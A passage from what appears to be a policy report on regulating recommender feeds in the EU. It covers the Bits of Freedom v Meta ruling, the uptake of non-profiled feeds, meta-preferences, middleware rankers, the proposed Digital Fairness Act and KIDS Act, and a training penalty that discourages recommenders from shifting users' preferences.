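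Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4 per cent of users did not get them until at least mid-March. Bits of Freedom (2026) reports that Meta withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing. Meta told the court that it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in full proceedings. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had wanted €100 million. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, which is more than €10 million an hour.

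The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's design arguments, that the small downward arrow beside "For You" was too obscure, because it considered the arrow a common symbol for a menu. It did not decide whether Meta may remove functions from the alternative feed. Users who chose that feed lost direct access to private messages. Bits of Freedom (2025) had complained about this but had not made a legal claim about it.

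Checking compliance took months because Meta introduced the changes in stages and showed different versions to different users. The group's testers often couldn't tell whether they were looking at an experiment, a bug or a refusal to comply. By late August they concluded that Meta appeared to be following all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review the law but not the facts. The orders cover only the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could bring the old design back there too.

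Bits of Freedom won by showing how two apps behave. It didn't need internal data, a psychologist or a user harmed by the profiled feed, and it got a ruling within about a month of suing. Breaches of this rule are easier to prove than breaches of any other rule described so far. But the orders guarantee only that the option of a feed without profiling exists and lasts, and their effect on preferences depends on how many people use it.

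### How many people switch, and why defaults matter

There are few public figures on the use of non-profiled feeds. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research that would show, among other things, how often people switch. Fabbri ends his account of the Dutch case by asking whether users will use the control they have gained.

The closest figure for uptake comes from the X experiment, where 24 per cent of volunteers were already using the chronological feed, which X put side by side with the algorithmic one. Far fewer people use optional tools that they must look for. Screen-time and parental controls, for example, often reached fewer than 2 per cent of minors. The tools and users differ, so the gap can't be attributed to placement alone, but it suggests that a hidden feed will have few users.

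Meta can measure the effect of placement. For about two months in early 2026, roughly 4 per cent of its Dutch users still had the old interface while the rest had the new one. If Meta chose that group at random, comparing the two groups would show how many more people use a non-profiled feed when they can find it and keep it. The Commission could ask for the result under its powers to obtain data.

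Defaults have such influence because keeping them takes no effort, and because many people don't know there is an alternative or assume the company has picked the better one. Meta added to this influence by automatically returning users to the profiled feed, so they had to switch again at every visit. Suppose a determined user opens the app eight times a day and remembers to switch nine times out of ten. Over a week of 56 visits, she will still see the profiled feed five or six times on average, and her chance of avoiding it altogether is about 0.3 per cent.

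A legislator could make the non-profiled feed the default. This would reach people who never open a settings menu, and new users before an algorithm had influenced whom they follow. It would also give a less useful feed to many people who like personalisation, and their failure to switch back would be no better evidence of what they want than failure to opt out of a profiled feed. It would be fairer to let new users try each feed for a week and then ask them to pick one, with neither selected in advance. Platforms would resist, because a profiled feed lets them show more advertising based on interests and behaviour. But such a trial would follow from the EDPB's advice to present the options equally.

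### Why a choice of feed may not express a meta-preference

Even a free and informed choice between two feeds reveals only a little about how people want their tastes to develop. Someone may choose the chronological feed to keep up with friends and have no objection to an algorithm changing their interests. Someone else may keep returning to the profiled feed despite regretting it afterwards.

Ashton and Franklin classify tastes by whether a person likes something and whether they are glad to feel that way. People wish they didn't enjoy their guilty pleasures but are happy to enjoy their "righteous" ones. They can also dislike something, such as exercise, and either approve of the dislike or wish they didn't feel that way. Clicks and feed settings record at most whether a person likes something.

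Wishes about the future are a further kind of preference, which Ashton and Franklin call conative. They point out that having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to lose it. A system that removed every guilty pleasure from the feed would therefore often go against its users' wishes. Ashton and Franklin also think it is bad for a recommender to stop people from acquiring tastes they want, because this may trap them in a state they would like to leave. A feed without profiling doesn't respond to someone lingering on gambling clips by serving more of them, but it has this weakness because it can't help a reluctant runner come to enjoy running.

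Meta-preferences are fairly stable. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now but not their wish to be healthy. A chronic illness, however, can change even that wish. So a platform could reasonably ask about meta-preferences occasionally rather than at every visit, but should not treat the answers as permanent.

### Asking people how they want to change

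Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn meta-preferences, partly by letting users reject wrongly inferred tastes. If a user has watched several musicals from the 1970s, the recommender could list them and ask whether they reflect a real taste. If the user says no, the recommender would treat the viewing as an anomaly instead of a sudden change in preferences.

Some existing controls come close to letting users choose how their feed is ranked. Reviglio and Fabbri describe how Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, lets users select or remove tags for their inferred interests. A broad category such as food divides into narrower ones such as traditional snacks, and users can set how much weight each gets. People vs Big Tech, a campaign network, proposes nine interface changes, including controls over the signals a feed uses.

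These controls record what people want to see, so a platform would have to ask separately how they want to change. It might ask whether a user would like to be more interested in a subject a year from now, whether the feed should help, and which methods the user would accept. Ashton and Franklin propose that the recommender ask for consent before showing an item likely to change the user.

Consent to single items is a poor safeguard against gradual change. In the ten-round example, each showing of item B raises the user's probability of clicking on it by only 0.05. A user might accept each of these steps but refuse a plan to raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.70. The system should therefore ask for consent to the whole sequence of recommendations.

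To ask users for consent, a company needs a recommender that can predict how its recommendations will change them, which a system that predicts only the next click can't do. Building one also creates a risk, because a company that makes these predictions to warn users could use them to find the most profitable changes.

More fundamentally, a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first, as Alice's assistant did, and then change their preferences with their approval. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easy this would be, but rewarding a system for preference changes that users later endorse would encourage this.

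A platform could reduce this risk by recording people's answers before the feed has had much time to influence them, and by leaving those answers out of what the system is trained to maximise. It could also let an outside body ask the questions and compare the answers with those of users who have a different feed. None of these measures is complete, since relying on an early answer can hold back someone who has changed their mind for good reasons, and outside surveys still question people who have already been exposed to the feed. When an old answer conflicts with a new one, the cautious response is to pause the change and ask again, without assuming that either answer is the true one.

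Frequent questions would also cause problems, because answers depend on wording, people don't always report their preferences accurately, and many users would dismiss the prompts. Article 25 lists repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines. An annual review of inferred interests, which users could also open at any time, would avoid most of the repeated prompts.

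### Ranking by independent firms

The options so far all rely on the platform to offer an alternative feed, although the platform earns less when people use it. Middleware would remove that conflict of interest by letting another company, a charity or a hobbyist do the ranking. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford promoted the idea in 2020 as a way to reduce the power of large platforms without handing it to governments.

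Bluesky, a social network where posts, likes and follows are public, has worked partly in this way since 2023. Anyone can run a custom feed on their own server. When a user opens one, Bluesky's server sends the operator a request that can identify the user's account. The operator replies with an ordered list of post identifiers, so it doesn't have to store or deliver the posts themselves. Bluesky then fetches the posts, applies its own moderation and the user's blocks, and displays the result.

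On Bluesky, a feed's operator can show everyone the same posts, such as recent ones about birds, or personalise the feed, for example by finding people who liked the same posts as the user and showing what else they liked. Users can keep several feeds and switch between them. However, Bluesky supplies the feeds that a new account starts with, which still gives the platform an advantage.

Because so much on Bluesky is public, an operator can build a personalised feed without being given users' private data. It still learns which accounts open its feed and when, which could be sensitive if the feed concerns an illness or a political cause. The privacy problem is far greater on a platform such as Facebook, where an independent ranker would need friends-only posts from people who had not agreed to share them with it. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a personality quiz that about 270,000 people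 installed gave its developer data on as many as 87 million people, most of them friends of those who took it.

The browser extensions that researchers used to rerank posts are also middleware, and they need no cooperation from the platform. But they have to read everything on the screen. Ranking on the user's own device would keep that data there, though it would limit the ranker to small models and to the posts the platform sends.

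**Who pays.** People who run custom feeds on Bluesky pay for their own servers. This is affordable for a list of posts about birds, but expensive if a language model has to read every post. Subscriptions would limit the better feeds to people who can pay. Advertising would give an independent ranking firm the same reason to maximise engagement that the platform has. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives, several of them commercial, that can make a platform's recommendations differ from independent advice. A new ranking firm would be free of some of these, but its independence would depend on its source of income. Public funding or a levy on platforms might avoid this problem, but would lead to disputes over which feeds deserve the money.

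EU law does not make clear who is liable when a separate firm ranks a platform's feed. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores and publicly distributes information for its users. A firm that only returns a list of post identifiers may fall outside that definition, and so not have to disclose its ranking parameters. It would almost certainly have too few users for the duty to assess systemic risks to apply. The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers firms of any size, so it would still apply to the firm if it used AI.

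Suppose the woman in the dieting example had chosen a "wellness" feed from a ranking firm with 200,000 users. The platform would say it had not ranked the videos, and the firm would say it had not hosted them. A law could make the platform vet every ranking firm, but the platform could then use the vetting to keep out competitors. A better law would give ranking firms of any size the duties that concern ranking, and leave the platform responsible for illegal posts and for the security of the data it shares.

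The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to allow independent rankers. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as gatekeepers, has rules on ranking and data that constrain how recommenders are designed, but Franck and Peitz conclude that it does not regulate the power to recommend as such. For now, middleware depends on platforms choosing to allow it, and the companies that earn the most from ranking have the least reason to allow it.

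### What users give up

Personalisation is useful to people, although its value is hard to measure. When researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, the users spent much less time on the platforms. They may have been bored, or they may have found it easier to stop, and the drop in time spent doesn't show which. Reviglio and Fabbri, who favour more user control, still call the usefulness of a completely non-personalised experience "quite debatable".

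The alternatives have their own biases. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most. If someone follows 50 friends who each post once a day and two news outlets that each post 50 times a day, two-thirds of the feed will come from the outlets. A feed ranked by popularity favours the majority's tastes. If 600 of 1,000 users like football and the other 400 are split evenly among forty hobbies, each hobby has only ten followers, so the feed will show football to everyone. Posts that are already popular then get even more views. Over time, such a feed could draw people with unusual interests towards what most others like, which is itself a preference shift. But because it doesn't respond to an individual's behaviour, it can't draw someone deeper and deeper into content that exploits their particular weakness.

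Reviglio and Fabbri suggest giving users more than an all-or-nothing choice about personalisation. Users could set the proportion of personalised posts, or switch between several profiles. They could also clear their history but save the old profile to restore later if they wanted. TikTok and Instagram already offer a reset. This clears what the system has inferred about a person but doesn't remove any tastes the person has acquired, which the system may soon detect again.

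People may also choose feeds that narrow what they see. A committed partisan can pick a feed that contains only one side, and someone with an eating disorder can pick one about fasting. Independent feeds would make both easier. The two rankings that most clearly reduced polarization in the experiment by Stray and colleagues would have to compete with such feeds for users, and participants found the alternative rankings slightly worse to use. The users who chose those two rankings might well be the least hostile to begin with.

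If an adult makes an informed and lasting choice to have a narrow feed, its narrowness alone is not a reason to intervene. A regulator who overrode that choice would be deciding which interests people ought to have, and would need a better justification than a preference for variety. The case for intervening is stronger for children, and for adults whose choice is driven by illness or compulsion. Offering a choice of feeds won't protect either group if the most harmful feed is among the options, so protecting them would require limits on the feeds themselves.

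## Limits on addictive and manipulative design

A law can regulate how a service keeps people watching while leaving the choice of content to the company. Some such rules target dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to push people into decisions they would not otherwise make, for example by hiding the "no" button behind several menus. Others target addictive design, meaning features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks (counters that reward people for returning every day). EU law has prohibited many dark patterns for years. It has no binding rule written specifically for addictive design, but the Commission proposed two laws containing such rules in the autumn of 2026. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes these as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative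 provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

### The gap in existing law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interfaces on online platforms. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the interface harmed anyone. The Amsterdam court partly relied on this article in its ruling against Meta.

The article covers only online platforms, which publicly distribute what their users post, so it does not apply to a streaming service that shows only its own films. It also excludes any practice already covered by data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

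That directive, adopted in 2005, is the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers. The explanatory text of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls it a "general safety net". The directive applies to all traders, including foreign ones that target people in the EU, before, during and after a transaction. It lists some practices that are always unfair. For most others, an authority has to show that the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. This test resembles the AI Act's test for manipulation but does not require significant harm.

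Addictive features are hard to bring under either law. According to Freshfields, the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found that applying the directive to these features would require case-by-case analysis and that the lack of specific provisions may create legal uncertainty. The review also considered the EU's general product safety law. That law might help, but only if a court read it as protecting people's time and mental health.

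If a streaming service uses autoplay, for example, only consumer law applies. If a social network uses it, the authorities must first work out whether consumer law covers the practice, because Article 25 excludes practices that consumer law covers. They would then have to make a separate case for each feature on each service.

The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. Some of their opponents partly agree. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design but has not stopped it from spreading. Domínguez de Olazábal blames the complex legal assessment that authorities must make before they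 can call a practice unfair.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and it was still a proposal in early December. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the text. Neither had taken a position the day after publication, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so even if Parliament and the Council adopted it at the end of 2027, companies would not have to comply until about the end of 2028.

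The Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to write it into their own law. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, so this change would allow it to take action against companies itself.

**Continued use as a commercial decision.** Under Article 3(3) of the draft, continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the type of decision that consumer law protects. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that the draft consolidates an interpretation that had already emerged under the directive. This interpretation matters most for free services, where people give their time and attention but may never buy anything. An authority could argue that a design is unfair because it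 keeps people scrolling when they would otherwise have stopped.

Companies can measure a feature's effect on how long people stay much more easily than a change in taste. A platform can turn autoplay off for a random group of users and compare how long the two groups stay. A difference would not prove that autoplay is unfair, since a better film also keeps people watching longer. The authority would still need to explain why autoplay distorts the decision to continue instead of giving people a good reason to stay.

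**Vulnerable consumers.** When a practice targets vulnerable people, authorities can judge it by its effect on them rather than on the average consumer. The directive defined vulnerability by mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal refers to disability, age and credulity, and adds any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Severe loneliness after a bereavement might qualify under this wording, whereas the AI Act's rule on exploiting vulnerabilities does not cover loneliness.

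The gravity requirement could exclude more ordinary situations. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that online vulnerability depends on circumstances such as exhaustion, distress or money worries, and that companies infer these weaknesses from users' behaviour and adapt to them. For example, people who are tired at midnight are easier to keep on an app, but an authority may struggle to classify tiredness as grave.

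**Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 would prohibit any trader with an online interface from designing it in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise substantially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to that of Article 25, but Article 10 would also apply to the streaming service. An annex lists ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated refusal processes and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. To establish a breach, the authority would only have to show that a company used one of them.

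The Commission could add to the blacklist through a delegated act, a measure that updates a law without a full legislative procedure. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and think it should extend to the whole list of unfair practices, including offline ones. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether the Commission can create outright bans in this way, because under EU law only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law.

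The proposal may also narrow the scope of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which excludes practices covered by consumer law. The European Commission says that references in other laws to the old directive must be read as references to the new regulation. If continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, consumer law will cover many manipulative features on social media, and Article 25 will exclude them. Read literally, the exclusion then moves these cases from the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act to those that enforce consumer law. Domínguez de Olazábal asks legislators to clarify how the two laws relate.

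**Fines.** *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that the penalties come through a separate enforcement reform, which the Commission proposed on the same day. For infringements that are widespread across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion worldwide and €5 billion in the affected countries, the Commission's maximum would be €6 billion, while a national authority's could be as low as €200 million.

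### Off switches for addictive features

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. For adults, Article 17 largely requires companies to provide a way to turn these features off; it does not ban them.

Domínguez de Olazábal's examples do not include personalised recommendation, but they are introduced with "such as", so the list may not be complete. The Commission has considered the question. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* reports that in early 2025 the options included letting users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations. A child safety panel's report, published by the European Commission, and the February 2026 preliminary findings against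 TikTok both list recommendation algorithms alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and persistent notifications.

Whether Article 17 covers personalised recommendation matters most for smaller services. Very large platforms must already offer a feed without profiling under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, but a video app with 20 million users in the EU does not have to. If Article 17 covers recommendation, users of such an app would gain a similar option. If it does not, they could turn off autoplay but could not stop the app from choosing videos based on their past behaviour. The Commission might be able to add recommendation later, because Article 17 gives it updating powers like those in Article 10.

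For minors, the proposal relies heavily on the KIDS Act, which the Commission had proposed in September and would restrict several of the same features more strictly. The Digital Fairness Act itself sets a stronger default where money is involved, requiring games to disable paid virtual currencies for minors until a parent approves them.

An authority could enforce Article 17 fairly easily if a listed feature had no off switch. Any breach of the Act's digital fairness chapter automatically counts as unfair, so the authority wouldn't have to show that the missing switch changed anyone's behaviour. A badly designed switch would be harder to judge, but Article 29 prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter. That would probably cover a switch that resets itself, as Meta's choice of feed did in the Netherlands.

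The effect of a good switch on the rest of the law is less clear. A company that provides one may argue that its streaks or endless scrolling can't also be manipulative under Article 10, because anyone who objects can turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal warns against letting the switch become "a convenient defense for manipulation". Legislators could prevent this by adding a sentence that says complying with Article 17 does not make a feature fair.

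### Who should have to act, the user or the company?

The Commission considered a stricter rule requiring companies to switch these features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the option in its impact assessment partly because the rule might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. This argument has substance, because many people like it when the next episode starts by itself, and a service would be worse for them if they had to turn on a dozen features one at a time.

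EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) recommends a stricter rule, under which any feature that encourages people to spend time or money would be off by default. The paper also recommends presuming that addictive design is unfair if it removes the cues that prompt people to stop or uses emotional profiling. A company would then have to defend such a feature without the authority first having to build a case against it.

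The argument against relying on off switches is that users have to turn the feature off themselves, and the low uptake of screen-time tools among minors suggests that few will. Suppose that 100 of an app's 1,000 users regularly stay longer than they mean to because of autoplay, and that 20 of the 1,000 turn it off. Even if all 20 are among those 100, the switch doesn't help the other 80.

With autoplay off by default, all 100 would start out protected. Some would turn it on, perhaps beginning with those who have the strongest habit, so the rule would not protect everyone it is meant for. But if half of the 100 left autoplay off, the rule would still help more than twice as many people as the switch would. Each of the other 900 who wants autoplay would need one tap to turn it on, provided the company makes the setting easy to find.

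Domínguez de Olazábal also argues that people may enjoy a service and still not want a company to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intend. Such meta-preferences can also favor keeping a feature. People don't always want to lose their guilty pleasures, so a regulator can't infer from their regrets that they want autoplay removed.

The Commission has limited support from public opinion. It consulted the public from July to October 2025, and Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72 per cent of respondents wanted new binding rules. A smaller majority of those who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent, wanted people to be able to opt in to such features, as Domínguez de Olazábal points out. The respondents were also volunteers with an interest in the subject.

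The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, or about €30 for each person in the EU. This includes the value of lost time, which does not qualify as harm under the AI Act's ban when it occurs alone. The estimate covers the proposed measures together, so it can't be used to work out how much more harm a default-off rule would have prevented.

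Critics of the stricter rule see it as paternalistic, meaning that officials would be overriding people's choices for their own good. A default is a mild kind of paternalism because it forbids nothing. Leaving the features on is also a decision made for the user, by a company with a financial interest in the result. Either default does little harm to an adult with no particular difficulty. The stronger argument for having the features off by default concerns compulsive users, because switching them off takes the self-control that these users lack at that moment.

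Both approaches carry a practical risk. Domínguez de Olazábal compares off switches with cookie banners, where companies made the consent process difficult and the public's frustration then became an argument against privacy law. A default-off rule could have a similar result if apps kept asking people to turn features on. The proposed ban on repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision would limit these requests, though it probably wouldn't prevent the first one.

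Platforms could gather evidence on some of this argument by turning autoplay on for a random half of new users and off for the other half, then asking everyone a month later which setting they want to keep. If most people in both groups chose autoplay, the Commission's concern about the consumer experience would look well founded. If most people in each group kept the setting they were given, the default would be determining their choice, and the company's interest would be a poor reason for choosing that default.

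### The objection to the word "addictive"

Industry groups object to "addictive design" as a category. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, calls it a "made-up category". It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and can't be diagnosed, and that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. In its view, a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to anything engaging, from books to television, and would lead to arbitrary enforcement.

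TikTok made a more moderate version of this argument in the consultation. According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, the company favors the term "persuasive design" and says that the science of digital addiction is still evolving and that screen time alone is a poor measure of harm. It prefers risk assessments to general bans on features such as autoplay. It also wants any new duty to exempt very large platforms that the Digital Services Act already regulates, which would leave out the services on which people spend the most time.

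The medical point is largely correct. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder as an illness but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. A legislator who claimed that autoplay causes a disease would go beyond the evidence. The experiments on real feeds described earlier don't support that claim either, because they changed the ranking or the content and did not test autoplay or endless scrolling separately.

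Consumer law has never required proof that a practice causes illness. It prohibits a false claim that a product is nearly sold out because the claim distorts the buyer's decision, whether or not the buyer suffers afterwards. A regulator could treat compulsive use the same way, by asking whether people stay on a service after they have decided to leave. Internal documents from TikTok and Meta show that companies already study compulsive use.

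ITIF's objection about vagueness is harder to answer. A good novel can also keep people up past midnight, and "excessive" has no meaning without some idea of how much use is right. Naming particular features in the law solves this problem for those features, because a company can tell whether its app has autoplay. For any feature the law does not name, such as a new kind of reward in a game, an authority would still have to decide whether it encourages excessive use or is simply fun.

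Game developers are worried about this boundary. *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which two European trade bodies use those words to describe the proposed limits on loot boxes, virtual currencies, pay-to-win features and "retention mechanics". Retention mechanics, such as daily login rewards, are often part of the game itself, so they are harder to separate from it than autoplay is from a video.

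Defining addictive design by a measurable effect, without implying a medical condition, would be the least damaging answer for both sides. For example, a feature could count if a controlled test shows that it substantially increases the share of people who stay longer than they had planned. A feature wouldn't qualify just for being fun. The test would need a reliable way to record people's plans, and companies would have to run it honestly.

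### What the KIDS Act would add for minors

The arguments about paternalism are weaker for children, and European institutions have been more willing to restrict children's feeds. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security, and the Commission issued non-binding guidelines in July 2025 on how to do so. According to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, platforms should disable features such as streaks, autoplay and push notifications for children by default, and give more weight to what children say they want than to how they behave.

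The European Parliament asked for more in a resolution on protecting minors online, which members adopted by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). Its demands include a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and an end to recommending content to them based on profiling (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The resolution has no legal force.

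The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would make some of the guidance binding. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, describes Article 9, which would prohibit social media and video-sharing platforms from adopting any design that aims to make minors use them compulsively or too much, or that will probably have this effect. The designs it identifies include:

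- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications meant to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or lose benefits

Unlike an adult under the Digital Fairness Act, a minor would therefore not have to find an off switch. An authority could act on a design's likely effect, without having to prove that any child had become dependent or that the company intended it.

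The KIDS Act would also set different conditions for accounts at different ages. The table shows the rules for social media and video-sharing services as Galissaire describes them.

| Age | Account |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account of their own, except that guardians may control access to certain video services designed for younger children |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent or guardian sets up and supervises, with limits on features, contacts and screen time |
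| 15 to 17 | Their own account without parental permission, with the design protections still in place |

The protections apply unless the company has established that a user is over 18, so adults whose age it hasn't established would get the version for minors, with no endless feed and no streaks. On social media and video platforms, this could partly bring back the default-off rule that the Commission rejected for adults in the Digital Fairness Act. How many adults are affected will depend on the age checks, which raise privacy problems.

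The bill's rule against relying solely on engagement to recommend content to minors is narrower than Parliament's demand for a ban on engagement-based recommenders, and the word "solely" could make the rule much weaker.

A hypothetical example shows why. A platform scores two videos for a 15-year-old on a scale from 0 to 1. A fasting video gets 0.80 for expected engagement and 0.10 for fit with the interests she has stated. A recipe video gets 0.50 and 0.90. If engagement makes up 90 per cent of the final score, the fasting video ranks first, by 0.73 to 0.54. With equal weights, the recipe video ranks first, by 0.70 to 0.45. The recipe video ranks first only if the weight on engagement is below about 73 per cent, yet a platform with a weight of 99 per cent could say that it does not rely solely on engagement.

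The authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act would also supervise platforms under the KIDS Act. Galissaire notes that the same feature may now fall under the Digital Services Act, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and possibly consumer law, which makes coordination between authorities more important. The tech industry complains about this overlap too. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a statement from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, Peters (2026) contrasts the Digital Fairness Act with the Commission's promise to cut red tape. Overlap does burden companies, since they may have to justify one scrolling feed to several authorities that use different tests.

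### What design rules can do about preference change

Some preference changes come directly from design. A streak rewards people for opening an app every day, and a person who does something daily may come to want to do it. A rule against streaks prevents this change by removing its cause. Officials can enforce the rule without deciding which videos are good for people or looking at the content of the feed.

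Design rules have much less influence on tastes for particular content, because they reduce how much people see but the ranking still selects the content. In the ten-round example, suppose that removing autoplay leads the user to stop after seven rounds. The planning system still prefers item B, which earns 2.45 expected clicks against 2.10 for A. The user's probability of clicking on B rises to 0.55 instead of 0.70, so the shift is smaller but goes in the same direction.

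A large enough cut would change the system's strategy. With fewer than five rounds, showing B never makes up for the clicks lost at the start, so the system shows A and doesn't shift the user's tastes. But this works only if the system plans for a single session. If it plans for a month of use, ten short sessions are as good as one long one. Real feeds also show people hundreds of items, and removing autoplay is unlikely to bring that number anywhere near the point where shifting preferences no longer increases total clicks.

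Removing autoplay could also improve the data a recommender system learns from. When the next video starts by itself, viewing time partly reflects that the user didn't stop it. If people have to tap to play a video, the system gets a little more information about what they chose. But it would also learn from taps on misleading thumbnails, so a platform could end up with less passive viewing and more clickbait.

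The dieting and jazz examples show how differently these rules affect harmful and harmless changes. A break after 30 minutes would give the woman whose feed moved from recipes to fasting a chance to stop, and might delay or prevent her illness. But when she came back, the same system would offer her the next fasting video. The music service could turn off autoplay for everyone and still lead its listener towards jazz, one song at a time.

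Companies will also adapt. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive patterns follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. A company that must give up one feature still has a reason to look for another, so it matters that regulators can update the rules. The company may also turn to its ranking system. If people have to decide whether to watch another video, the company gains more from a ranking system that is good at getting them to say yes. A limit on design could therefore give companies more reason to optimize ranking for this purpose, unless regulators also examine what companies train their recommenders to achieve.

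## Testing and limiting what a recommender is trained to pursue

A recommender's training objective is the quantity it learns to maximise, and most of the rules described so far let the company choose it. The main exceptions are the European Commission's request that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, and the proposed KIDS Act's ban on relying solely on engagement for minors. Neither specifies what a recommender should pursue instead. Researchers have suggested that a company could lower a recommender's score when it changes what users want, that an auditor could compare the feed with a more neutral one, or that a law could make platforms pursue users' long-term interests and check the results against control groups. All of these proposals require measuring how a feed affects people and choosing a baseline for comparison.

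### Estimating a shift before release

The 2022 simulation in which a planning recommender pushed users toward a narrow range of tastes mainly tested a remedy. Carroll and colleagues want companies to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it, and to train it to avoid changes that nobody has good reason to trust.

The company trains a model to predict each user's next preferences from records of what the user was shown and chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the company checks the prediction by asking whether someone with the predicted preferences would probably have made the choice the user actually made. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

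The company can then simulate a recommender it has never released. The model estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers a list of items, and the model predicts which one the user would choose. The simulation adds that choice to the user's history and repeats these steps. After many rounds with many simulated users, the company has a forecast of how people's preferences would change.

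The next step compares this forecast with a path that the designers consider safe. Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the chosen item as another list, *x*ₜ. Engagement is *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ, the product of the two lists, which is large when the item has features the user likes. If *s*ₜ stands for the preferences on the safe path, the difference between the two paths is

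*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*s*ₜ]

where E is the average over possible outcomes. *D* is the engagement that would disappear if the same items went to a user with the safe preferences. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because it can be negative, and it ignores any new taste that the feed doesn't exploit.

Carroll and colleagues used two safe paths. On one, users keep their initial preferences, and on the other they develop the preferences they would have had with a random feed. The training objective becomes

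engagement − *a* × *D*(initial) − *b* × *D*(random)

where *a* and *b* set the size of the penalties. In the experiments both were in effect one third, which is the same as telling the system to maximise the sum of three scores: engagement under the user's actual preferences, under the initial ones and under the random-feed ones.

### Results with simulated users

All the users were simulated. They followed a rule adapted from economic theory, under which people drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and used 7,500 to train the model. The table shows the results when the recommenders could train directly on the simulated users.

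| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planning system led users to items they would have valued at slightly below zero at the start. Adding the penalty made it choose items that suited their original tastes well. A system trained to maximise the sum got the highest sum, as expected, so these figures mostly show that the penalty can work when the designers know exactly how users change.

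A real company doesn't know that, so the researchers trained the planning systems again using only the model learned from past choices, then tested them on the simulated users. The system with the penalty scored 15.52 on the sum, and the one without it scored 3.36. The method also worked fairly well when given a partly wrong assumption about how people choose.

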